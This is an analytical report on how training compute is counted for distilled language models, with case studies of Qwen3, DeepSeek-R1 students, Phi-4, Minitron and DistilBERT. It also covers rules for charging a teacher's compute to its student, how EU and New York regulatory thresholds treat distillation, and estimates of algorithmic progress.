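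Meta says that the 3-billion-parameter model beats Gemma 2 2B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini at following instructions and summarizing, and that the smaller model is competitive with Gemma. It doesn't report results for a version trained from scratch, or for one pruned and then retrained without a teacher, so the contributions of the inherited parameters, the teachers and the 9 trillion tokens of text can't be separated.

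### Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen Team trained every Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens, whatever its size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports that the base models, which have only been pre-trained, perform about as well as Qwen2.5 base models roughly twice as large. For instance, Qwen3-8B matches Qwen2.5-14B.

The older models had about twice the parameters but trained on half as much text, so training took about the same compute. Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Qwen2.5-14B took 1.5 × 10²⁴. In the five pairs that the team lists, the newer model used between 13% less and 14% more training compute than the older one. The newer models need much less compute to run because they have about half the parameters.

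Something other than the amount of text must have helped too. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.013 for Qwen3-8B and 1.989 for Qwen2.5-14B, so on size and token count alone the newer model should be slightly worse. Better data is a likely cause. Qwen2.5 models generated trillions of the new tokens as textbooks, questions and answers, and code, so even the base models were trained partly on other models' output.

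Alibaba then put its two main models, Qwen3-32B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B-A22B, through four stages of post-training. These included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For the five smaller dense models and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Alibaba instead used what it calls "strong-to-weak distillation". Each of these students first trained on answers from teacher models, then went through on-policy distillation from one of the two large models.

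The team compared the second step with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, using only mathematics and coding problems. Both runs started from the same model, which had already been trained on the teachers' answers.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' answers only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | Not given |
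| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. This is good evidence that a developer who already has a strong reasoning model should distill from it. But the teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, and the 1,800 GPU hours for distillation don't include that training, so the result doesn't show that distillation could replace reinforcement learning altogether.

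The Qwen Team also claims that distillation extends the range of problems the student can solve, while reinforcement learning doesn't. When the student had 64 attempts at each problem, distillation raised the share it solved from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 AIME. Reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. Each exam has 30 problems, so each gain is one additional problem.

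The team's most striking example is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scores 80.4 on the 2024 AIME with 3 billion active parameters, while QwQ-32B, Alibaba's earlier reasoning model, scores 79.5 with 32 billion. The team takes this as proof that its distillation works, but it also reports that Qwen3's mixture-of-experts base models were already comparable with Qwen2.5's dense ones at a tenth of the active parameters. Alibaba built QwQ-32B on a dense Qwen2.5 model, so the tenfold reduction in active parameters was there before post-training began. Distillation gave the smaller model the reasoning ability that QwQ-32B had got largely from reinforcement learning.

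The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two steps for the small models in a later Alibaba series that also handles images. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026), a variant of on-policy distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 10 to above 41 in 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning reached about 25 in the same number of updates and 35 after 240, though the 8-billion-parameter teacher had already had 105 steps of reinforcement learning on the same task. On a set of logic puzzles, ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed midway through training and never caught up with its teacher.

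*Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a small school-mathematics model whose developers had no teacher model of their own, argues that distillation has hidden costs. Using DeepSeek-R1 as an on-policy teacher would have required at least one extra eight-GPU server to run it. The developers used only reinforcement learning, which took 13,109 GPU hours on a single server and cost about $26,000. They didn't distill the same model for comparison, but their figures show that reinforcement learning on a small model can be affordable.

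### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning traces. It did not use reinforcement learning on these smaller models. The smallest scored 28.9 on the 2024 AIME, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far more general model without a reasoning mode, scored 11.1.

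DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of one student. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0 on the 2024 AIME and 55.0 on GPQA Diamond. The student, trained on R1's traces, scored 72.6 and 62.1. Both started from the same pre-trained model, so this comparison isolates the effect of post-training better than most evidence from finished models.

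That depends, however, on how good DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was. Less than two months later, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which it built from the same Qwen2.5-32B, mainly with reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B scores 79.5 on the 2024 AIME, above DeepSeek's student. Alibaba first gave it some examples of reasoning and hasn't said where they came from, so a teacher may have been involved here too. Even so, reinforcement learning could clearly get more than 47.0 from that base model.

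The 2024 AIME also flatters DeepSeek's students. The Qwen Team tested them on the 2025 exam, which took place after DeepSeek had released them.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 70.0 | −9.8 |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 56.3 | −13.7 |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 49.6 | −23.0 |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 44.5 | −25.2 |
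| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 69.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 67.3 | −8.7 |

The 32-billion-parameter student was 7 points behind its teacher on the 2024 exam and 20 points behind on the 2025 exam. The 2024 problems were public when DeepSeek prepared its data, so the students may have trained on them or on similar ones. They may also have learned to imitate solutions to familiar kinds of problems without learning to reason as well as R1 on new ones. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-8B held up better, but both came out after the 2025 exam, so they could have trained on its problems. Some of the difference is also luck, since each exam has only 30 problems. Estimates of how much training compute these students saved would vary considerably depending on which year's exam they used.

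### Phi and Minitron

Microsoft's Phi models are known mainly for their use of synthetic training data. Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or about 700 per parameter. About 40% of the training mix was synthetic text, and GPT-4o generated much of it, so Phi-4 depends heavily on a larger model.

Phi-4 beats its teacher, GPT-4o, on some tests. In the Qwen Team's comparison, it scores 56.1 to GPT-4o's 46.0 on GPQA Diamond and 80.8 to 77.2 on a set of mathematics problems. But on a test of following instructions exactly, it scores 62.1 to GPT-4o's 86.5. These results are roughly what one would expect, since Microsoft aimed the synthetic data at reasoning. For many uses, Phi-4 isn't a replacement for the much larger GPT-4o, despite its science and mathematics scores. In April 2025, Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4 on reasoning traces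 from OpenAI's o3-mini, a method DeepSeek had already used with traces from R1.

Nvidia's Minitron models are the best-documented case of pruning followed by distillation. Nvidia cut a 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, then retrained the smaller models on as little as a fortieth of the tokens needed to train them from scratch. Their MMLU scores were up to 16% higher than with training from scratch. But the total compute for all three models fell by a factor of only 1.8, because Nvidia still had to train the largest one in full.

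Nvidia later applied the method to other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 8B, without access to their original training data. It first fine-tuned each teacher on Nvidia's own data, because a teacher gives poorer guidance on text that differs from its training data. A developer can therefore build on a model that another company trained, but may need some extra computing to fine-tune it first.

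### Undisclosed teachers and missing comparisons

To separate the effects of distillation and overtraining in a finished model, a developer would need to train four versions of it, with and without a teacher, each for a moderate and a very long time. None of these developers has published such a set at the scale of its released models. Gemma 2's experiment compares training with and without a teacher but doesn't vary the length of training. The Qwen and DeepSeek comparisons concern post-training and start from models that had already had most of their training. A control run could be practical, at least for the smallest models, because repeating Qwen3-0.6B's pre-training would take less than a tenth of the compute that went into Qwen3-8B.

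Outsiders can sometimes use a calculation in place of a missing experiment, but only if they know the teacher's size and the number of tokens. Meta and Alibaba name their teachers, but Google doesn't name the one it used for Gemma 3, so outsiders can't calculate how much compute it took to run the teacher, let alone train it.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated July 31 and required by European Union disclosure rules, says that Gemini 3 models generated synthetic data for the Gemma 4 family, and that fine-tuned internal models may have done so too. It doesn't say how much data they generated or at which stage of training Google used it. Developers report the total amount of text on the form only as one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the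 middle range runs from far too few tokens to train a useful model to more than 800 tokens per parameter.

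## Counting the teacher's compute in the student's cost

Even if every developer named its teachers, analysts would still have to decide how much of a teacher's compute to count toward the student's total. Depending on the rule they use, that total ranges from the student's own training compute to nearly a hundred times as much.

### A worked example

In the four scenarios from Busbridge and colleagues, the student bears either all of the teacher's training or none of it. To allow for cases in between, let s be the student's share, from 0 to 1. With the teacher's inference counted in full, their cost equation becomes

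total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + s × 6 × N_T × D_T

Suppose a student with 2 billion parameters learns from a teacher's probabilities on 2 trillion tokens of text. The teacher has 27 billion parameters and trained on 13 trillion tokens, the same as Gemma 2 27B. The three terms are then

training the student: 6 × 2 billion × 2 trillion = 2.4 × 10²² FLOP

running the teacher: 2 × 27 billion × 2 trillion = 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

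training the teacher: 6 × 27 billion × 13 trillion = 2.11 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Including the compute used to run the teacher brings the student's total to 1.32 × 10²³ FLOP, 5.5 times its own training compute. Including all of the teacher's training compute as well brings it to 2.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 93 times. If the teacher's training compute is split evenly among ten such students, the total for each is 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 14 times.

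Dividing the equation by the student's own training compute shows what these multiples depend on:

multiple = 1 + N_T / (3 × N_S) + s × (N_T × D_T) / (N_S × D_S)

For this pair, the multiple is 1 + 4.5 + 87.75 × s. The student's token count cancels out of the middle term because a longer training run also gives the teacher more text to process. It remains in the last term, so the teacher's training adds proportionally less to the compute of a more overtrained student. If the student had trained on 20 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, the multiple would be only about 14, even with all of the teacher's training counted (s = 1).

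The number of students affects only the last term. If the teacher processes the text again for each student's training run, ten students need ten times as much teacher inference as one. A developer can spread that compute across students too, but only by storing the teacher's probabilities and reusing them. This table gives the multiple for each student when all the students share the teacher's training compute equally.

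| Number of students | Teacher runs again for each student | Developer stores the probabilities once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 93 |
| 10 | 14 | 10 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

Without storage, the multiple never falls below 5.5. When more than about 20 students share a teacher, running it for each student takes more compute than that student's share of the teacher's training.

The teacher's stored probabilities are useful only to students that train on the same text and have the same vocabulary. Text the teacher writes is easier to reuse, while on-policy distillation leaves nothing to store.

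If the teacher writes the 2 trillion tokens instead of scoring existing text, the equation gives the same 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, but this is more likely to be an underestimate because developers often generate several answers and keep the best. A developer who keeps a quarter of the text must generate four times as many tokens, which raises the multiple from 5.5 to 19.

The teacher's compute can look much smaller when measured in GPU hours. For Meta's two pruned Llama 3.2 models, running the teachers added only about 10% to the GPU hours used to train the students, partly because the student training seems to have used its GPUs inefficiently.

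### Rules for the teacher's share

The next table applies five rules to the 2-billion-parameter student. The split by tokens served uses an assumed lifetime total of 100 trillion tokens processed by the teacher: 2 trillion for each of ten students and 80 trillion for ordinary users. Each student's share of the teacher's training compute is therefore 2%.

| Rule | Teacher compute charged to the student | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of the student's own training |
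|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 2.4 × 10²² | 1 |
| Marginal cost only | Running the teacher | 1.3 × 10²³ | 5.5 |
| Split by tokens served | Running the teacher and 2% of its training | 1.7 × 10²³ | 7.3 |
| Equal split over ten students | Running the teacher and 10% of its training | 3.4 × 10²³ | 14 |
| Everything | Running the teacher and all of its training | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 93 |

Leaving the teacher's compute out of the student's total treats it as already spent, whether or not anyone trains the student. This makes sense for a developer who already has the teacher's stored probabilities and wants to know how large a student the remaining budget will cover. The total is a poor measure of efficiency, because a developer can lower it by moving work from the student to the teacher. Two students with the same total could have had teachers trained with 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

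The marginal cost is the extra compute used because the student exists. A company should use it when deciding whether to add one more small model to its range. But the marginal cost depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If it trained the teacher only to distill from it, the teacher's training is part of the marginal cost, and the multiple rises from 5.5 to 93. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a teacher was trained only for that purpose.

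Counting all of the teacher's compute shows how much a developer would need to make the student without access to anyone else's model. That is the relevant figure for, say, a government that wants to build a small model independently. But the totals for students that share a teacher can't be added together, because each includes the teacher's compute. Ten students at 2.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP each add up to 2.2 × 10²⁵, which is 6.5 times the compute that the ten students and their teacher actually took. Under this rule, a student is also always counted as taking more compute than its teacher, however good the distillation is.

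Splitting the teacher's compute equally among its students avoids the double counting and gives the average compute per student in a family of models. But a student's total can change after its training is finished. If developers later train ninety more students with the same teacher, the first student's multiple falls from 14 to 6.4. The rule also assigns a tiny student the same share of the teacher's compute as a large one, and assigns none to the teacher's users.

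Splitting the teacher's training compute by tokens served assigns it to the teacher's users, and of the five methods it is the closest to how a company recovers the cost of a model from its customers. It requires usage figures that companies keep private and a forecast of how much longer the teacher will be in use. It also treats all tokens as equally valuable, which is a bad assumption for reasoning traces. A student trained on 600 million tokens of the teacher's reasoning would be assigned 0.0006% of the teacher's training compute, even if most of its mathematical ability came from those tokens.

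No single rule suits every purpose, so it would help if developers published the three terms separately and said how many students have been distilled from the teacher. Readers could then choose the rule that fits their question, but they would need to apply it to both models in a comparison.

### Rented teachers

A developer may use another company's teacher model through an API, a service that lets a program send prompts to the model. The developer then pays per token and may not know how much compute the teacher uses.

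At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, 600 million tokens of reasoning traces would cost $6,000, and two trillion tokens for pre-training would cost $20 million. Training the 2-billion-parameter student would cost only about $35,000 if an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 38% of its top speed. At prices like these, renting a teacher makes sense for post-training but not for matching or generating a whole pre-training set.

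The API price works somewhat like a split by tokens served, because the owner hopes to recover the teacher's training cost from all its customers. It is still a bad substitute for a compute figure, because it may include a large profit or be set at a loss to win customers. The student's developer can reasonably record only the $6,000 in its books, but an estimate of the compute that produced the student's abilities must also take into account the teacher's training, which used the same amount of compute whoever paid for it.

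### Teachers of teachers

Many teacher models also learned from earlier models. The large Qwen3 models that taught Qwen3-8B, for instance, were trained on text from Qwen2.5 models. An analyst who adds a teacher's compute to its student's has to decide how many generations of earlier models to include.

Suppose the 27-billion-parameter teacher in the example was itself distilled from a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger model would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and running it over the teacher's 13 trillion tokens would take 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting all of this compute would raise the 2-billion-parameter student's multiple from 93 to about 2,000. If only a tenth of each teacher's total compute were counted toward its student, the multiple would be about 73, compared with 14 when the count stops at the first teacher.

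If an analyst counts only a fraction of each teacher's training compute toward its student, the amount counted for a distant ancestor shrinks at each step, so it matters less where the analyst stops. Counting all of it leaves no natural stopping point, and an ancestor that turns up by two routes should still be counted only once. Web pages now also contain a lot of text written by models, so strictly speaking, even a model with no named teacher has some unrecorded ones.

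### DistilBERT and the 3% figure

The published training times don't support the claim in some accounts that DistilBERT took 3% of the training compute of its teacher, Google's BERT. The figure probably comes from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT that was trained for much longer. The company Hugging Face trained DistilBERT for about 90 hours on eight Nvidia V100 chips, or about 720 GPU hours. For comparison, it cited RoBERTa's training, which took a day on 1,024 V100s, or about 24,600 GPU hours. DistilBERT's total is 2.9% of RoBERTa's.

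DistilBERT's teacher was the smaller of Google's two original BERT models. Google trained it for four days on 16 of its own chips, or about 1,540 chip hours. DistilBERT took nearly half as many chip hours. The two kinds of chip differ in speed, so this comparison of compute is imprecise, but 3% is far too low.

Even a correct figure of this kind would leave out the teacher's training. Hugging Face needed BERT to make DistilBERT, and it started the student from a selection of BERT's layers, so the student inherited some of its teacher's training directly. If all of BERT's training were counted toward one student, the total would be more than 100% of BERT's compute, however little the student's own run took. DistilBERT benefited users by running 60% faster than BERT while keeping about 97% of its performance. With so many users, any fair share of BERT's training would add very little compute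 per use.

### The 2,000-fold claim

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) at Lenovo claim a much larger saving in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*. They say that creating DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, is "over 2,000 times more compute-efficient" than training its ordinary counterpart, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The teacher was an updated version of DeepSeek-R1.

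Pre-training Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens takes an estimated 1.73 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the distilled model, assuming 600 million tokens of teacher-written text, running the teacher takes 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training the student on the text takes 2.9 × 10¹⁹, for a total of 8.5 × 10²⁰. Pre-training takes about 2,030 times as much compute as this total.

The calculation leaves out the distilled model's own pre-training. DeepSeek made the model by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already pre-trained, on the teacher's text. Wani and colleagues count the 1.73 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training for the other model in the comparison but not for the distilled one, although both depend on it. They also leave out the training of R1, which they list at 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in their table of models.

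| What the distilled model's total includes | Total (FLOP) | Relative to pre-training Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Running the teacher and fine-tuning the student | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 1/2,030 |
| The above and the student's pre-training | 1.73 × 10²⁴ | 1.0005 |
| The above and the teacher's training | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 |

Including the student's pre-training, the distilled model took 0.05% more compute than the pre-trained model it started from. It would be reasonable to exclude that pre-training because it had already been done, but then it must also be excluded from the total for Qwen3-8B, and the comparison is only between two kinds of post-training.

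The supposedly ordinary model is also distilled, because the comparison uses the scores of the finished Qwen3-8B, after Alibaba's own distillation. The on-policy step of that distillation took 1,800 GPU hours in Alibaba's experiment, and Wani and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's distillation took 622. These figures cover different work, and one is an estimate, but they suggest that the compute used for the two distillations differs by perhaps a few times, not thousands.

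The estimate of 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP is shaky. Wani and colleagues assume that DeepSeek used as many training examples as it did for the models distilled from the original R1, about 800,000, with an average of 750 tokens each. Reasoning traces for hard problems often run to many thousands of tokens, so the true figure may be several times higher. For the original set, DeepSeek also generated several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only correct ones, and the estimate omits the compute used to generate the discarded answers.

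Wani and colleagues also make an error in the opposite direction by counting all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters for every token, although R1 uses only 37 billion of them. Correcting this alone would cut the distillation total to 7.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and raise the claimed saving to about 24,000-fold. The same mistake inflates their claim that Qwen3-235B-A22B, which the distilled model slightly beats on the 2024 AIME, took nearly 60,000 times as much compute. That model uses 22 billion parameters per token, so their figure for its training compute is about ten times too high.

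The distilled model also doesn't beat Qwen3-8B on every benchmark. It scores 86 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 76 for Qwen3-8B, but 61.1 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 62. Other models in the study have similar labeling problems. For example, Wani and colleagues list Phi-4 as trained from scratch without distillation, although GPT-4o wrote much of its training data.

The paper mentions that distillation requires an existing teacher, and that a developer can reuse the teacher's text for several students. Its figure of 622 GPU hours is a useful rough estimate of the compute an organization needs to add reasoning ability if it already has a pre-trained 8-billion-parameter model and access to a strong teacher. The figure doesn't cover all the compute needed to make an 8-billion-parameter model.

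### Counting rules in databases and laws

Researchers who compile model databases and regulators who set compute thresholds have to choose a convention for counting the teacher's compute before they know how a given model was made. This table compares several conventions.

| Convention | Running the teacher | Training the teacher | Generating synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's operation count (6ND) | Not included | Not included | Not included |
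| European guidelines, models without systemic risk | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| European guidelines, test for systemic risk | Apparently included | Excluded, unless the student reuses the teacher's parameters | Included, unless the data is public |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, except when the student is a modified version of the teacher | Not mentioned |

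Epoch AI's method for estimating training compute is the usual source for the 6ND rule. It also includes a second approach, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they reach. Neither approach has a separate term for a teacher, so Wani and colleagues, who cite Epoch for the rule, added their own term for running one. If the teacher runs alongside the student on the same chips, the chip-time estimate includes its compute but 6ND does not. If the developer ran the teacher beforehand, an estimate based on the student's training time also leaves out the teacher's compute.

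### The European guidelines

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with further duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes systemic risk when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute counts toward that threshold. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

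The guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a text-generating model is general-purpose. For this threshold, providers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The 2-billion-parameter student in the example therefore has a total of 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. Counting the teacher's passes over the text would raise the total to 1.32 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it.

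For the 10²⁵ threshold, providers should in general count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Under the guidelines, this includes compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, even if the data is later discarded. If a teacher writes 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines don't mention a teacher that assigns probabilities to existing human text, but that compute probably counts too, because it contributes to the student's capabilities and isn't on the list of exclusions.

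That list of excluded compute includes the training of "parent model(s) used in distillation," so the student's total includes the teacher's inference but none of its training, which is close to the marginal-cost rule. If a student reuses a teacher's parameters, however, the compute used to train those parameters counts. A pruned student's total therefore includes its parent's training compute, while the total for a student of the same size that starts from random parameters and learns from the same teacher doesn't. Under this rule, the total for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student would also have to include the pre-training of Qwen3-8B, which would eliminate the 2,000-fold saving.

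Compute for generating synthetic data doesn't count if the data is publicly accessible, because a provider may be unable to tell such data from other public text. This rule is practical, but it can make a model's status depend on whether somebody publishes a dataset. For example, if a 70-billion-parameter student trains on 15 trillion tokens written by a 400-billion-parameter teacher, training the student takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the text takes 1.2 × 10²⁵. The student is above the threshold if the text stays private, because the total is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but below it if the text is public, because only the training compute counts. The European Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

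Some lawyers read the guidelines differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) advises that a smaller variant made by distillation or quantization counts as general-purpose if the original model did, because the variant's compute includes the original's. This reading is plausible for quantization, which stores the original's parameters at lower precision, but it is hard to reconcile with the annex on training compute when the student has entirely new parameters.

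The choice between estimating compute from chip time and counting operations can matter more than whether the teacher's compute is included. The annex illustrates the chip-time approach with an unnamed 1-billion-parameter language model trained for 370,000 GPU hours on H100s, which matches Meta's figures for its smallest Llama 3.2 model. Assuming that the chips ran at half their top speed, the European Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting operations for the Llama model gives 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is about a tenth as much and below the 10²³ threshold. Providers may use either approach if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, but for this model at least one of the two estimates must be far outside that margin.

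### New York's RAISE Act

An early New York State Senate text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered distilled models without adding the teacher's compute to the student's. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model. A student could therefore count as a frontier model however little compute its own training took. The definition of distillation covered training on a larger model's output as well as more direct methods, but only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities", and the bill didn't specify how similar they had to be.

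By the time the governor signed the act in December 2025, a distilled model also needed a compute cost above $5 million to qualify, according to a client alert on JD Supra. That threshold would have excluded most of the small models discussed so far. At $2 per GPU hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million hours. The 2-billion-parameter student would need about 18,000 hours for its own training, and fewer than 100,000 including the teacher's inference. The clause would mainly have affected large students of frontier models.

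The legislature then removed the clause. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new definition of a frontier model follows California's law and drops the distillation clause and the dollar threshold.

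The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that fine-tunes an existing model therefore has to include that model's original training. The definition doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data, so it gives no clear basis for adding a teacher's compute to a new student's total.

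A developer could therefore train a teacher with more than 10²⁶ operations and distill it into a new model that takes 10²⁵. The developer would have duties because of the teacher, including publishing a transparency report before releasing the teacher or a substantially modified version of it. The student would probably not count as a frontier model in its own right, even if it matched the teacher on every test.

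## Trends in the training compute needed for a fixed capability

Most studies of how fast training compute requirements are falling leave out the teacher's compute. The declines they measure therefore reflect both better methods and compute that has moved from the student's total to the teacher's. Published estimates of the decline range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. Much of that gap comes from differences in estimation method and in the models covered.

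### Two ways to estimate the trend

In the simpler method, an analyst picks a capability level, such as a score of 40 on some index, and finds the first model that reached it. The analyst then adds each later model that reached the level with less training compute than every model before it, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of these record holders' compute against their release dates. If the record falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, the compute needed is falling tenfold a year.

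As in the AlexNet comparison, the estimate depends on the capability level chosen. Epoch AI found that this choice can change estimates for image recognition by a factor of about ten. Better methods seem to explain little of the progress at an easy threshold, which early models could have reached with a modest amount of extra compute, but nearly all of it at a hard threshold, for which those models might have needed almost unlimited compute.

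The other method fits one formula relating capability, compute and time to all the models at once. Ho (2024) explains in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that this in effect averages over many thresholds, so researchers don't have to choose one. But the method needs a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling formula that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### About threefold a year in pre-training

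The usual baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the sizes, training tokens and losses of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia text and on an older benchmark called Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of a formula and chose one that predicted held-out results well:

L = A/(N × e^(g×t))^a + B/(D × e^(h×t))^b

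This is the Chinchilla formula without the irreducible loss E, where t is the number of years since a reference date. As methods improve, each parameter becomes more effective at rate g and each token at rate h. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at rate g + h.

The fit implies that the training compute needed for a fixed capability halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), which later writers usually round to 3. After a data update that left the central estimate unchanged, Epoch AI gives a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The study covers only pre-training, and its data end before the first Gemma model was released. It can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

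The trend implies a roughly 22,000-fold gain if extended from 2014 to 2023, far more than any saving that Ho and colleagues saw directly in their data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and they estimate that others in the literature add less than another factor of 10. They attribute much of the rest to innovations that save more compute at larger scales. The formula above does not include this effect, so its threefold rate is an average over models of very different sizes.

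*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) makes a more basic criticism. The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In reality, methods differ, and developers decide how much text and compute to use after seeing how well theirs work. If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the text and understates progress. If good methods let developers use less text, the fit overstates progress. Distillation could cause such an overstatement in more recent data, since a developer with a strong teacher model may choose a smaller training run.

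Whitfill simulated the problem using the study's own dates and dataset sizes and assuming a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact estimates seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

He also roughly estimates the actual bias. The exponent b is about 0.37 in the Chinchilla experiments, which held methods constant, but only about 0.04 in the 2024 study. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so the rate could be about nine times too high. Correcting for this would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13%.

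This calculation is less damaging than it looks. The 2024 formula leaves out the irreducible loss, E, and that alone would make the exponent small. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, 1% more text lowers the total loss of an 8-billion-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter by only about 0.03%, because most of the loss is irreducible. Leaving out E should shrink the estimated effect of time by a similar proportion, so the ratio of the two changes much less than ninefold. Whitfill calls the figure a first pass and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons. His general point still holds, and it applies to nearly every estimate based on models that developers chose to train. His preferred remedy is an experiment that assigns methods or compute at random.

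### Sixteenfold to sixtyfold a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. Its author, Aaron Scher, wanted to measure catch-up progress as simply as possible. He used the training compute estimates that Epoch AI rates "confident" or "likely" in its database, and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. He drew a line for every fifth point on the index. The table shows the nine levels he used for his weighted average. The last column gives the lowest and highest results when he removed one record holder at a time and redrew the line.

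| Score to reach | Record holders | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Range with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16-fold | 9 to 22 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold | 1.2 to 10 million |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11-fold | 8 to 13 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold | 8 to 33 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold | 50 to 320 |
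| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold | 14 to 26 |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold | 21 to 9,500 |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17-fold | 9 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold | 3,300 to 210,000 |

The lines for levels 50, 55 and 60 had only two models each and gave falls of 2-fold, 11-fold and 6-fold. The median across all twelve levels is 16-fold. Scher calculated the other headline figure by giving each of the nine levels in the table a subjective weight and averaging the slopes on a logarithmic scale, which gives 57-fold, or about 60.

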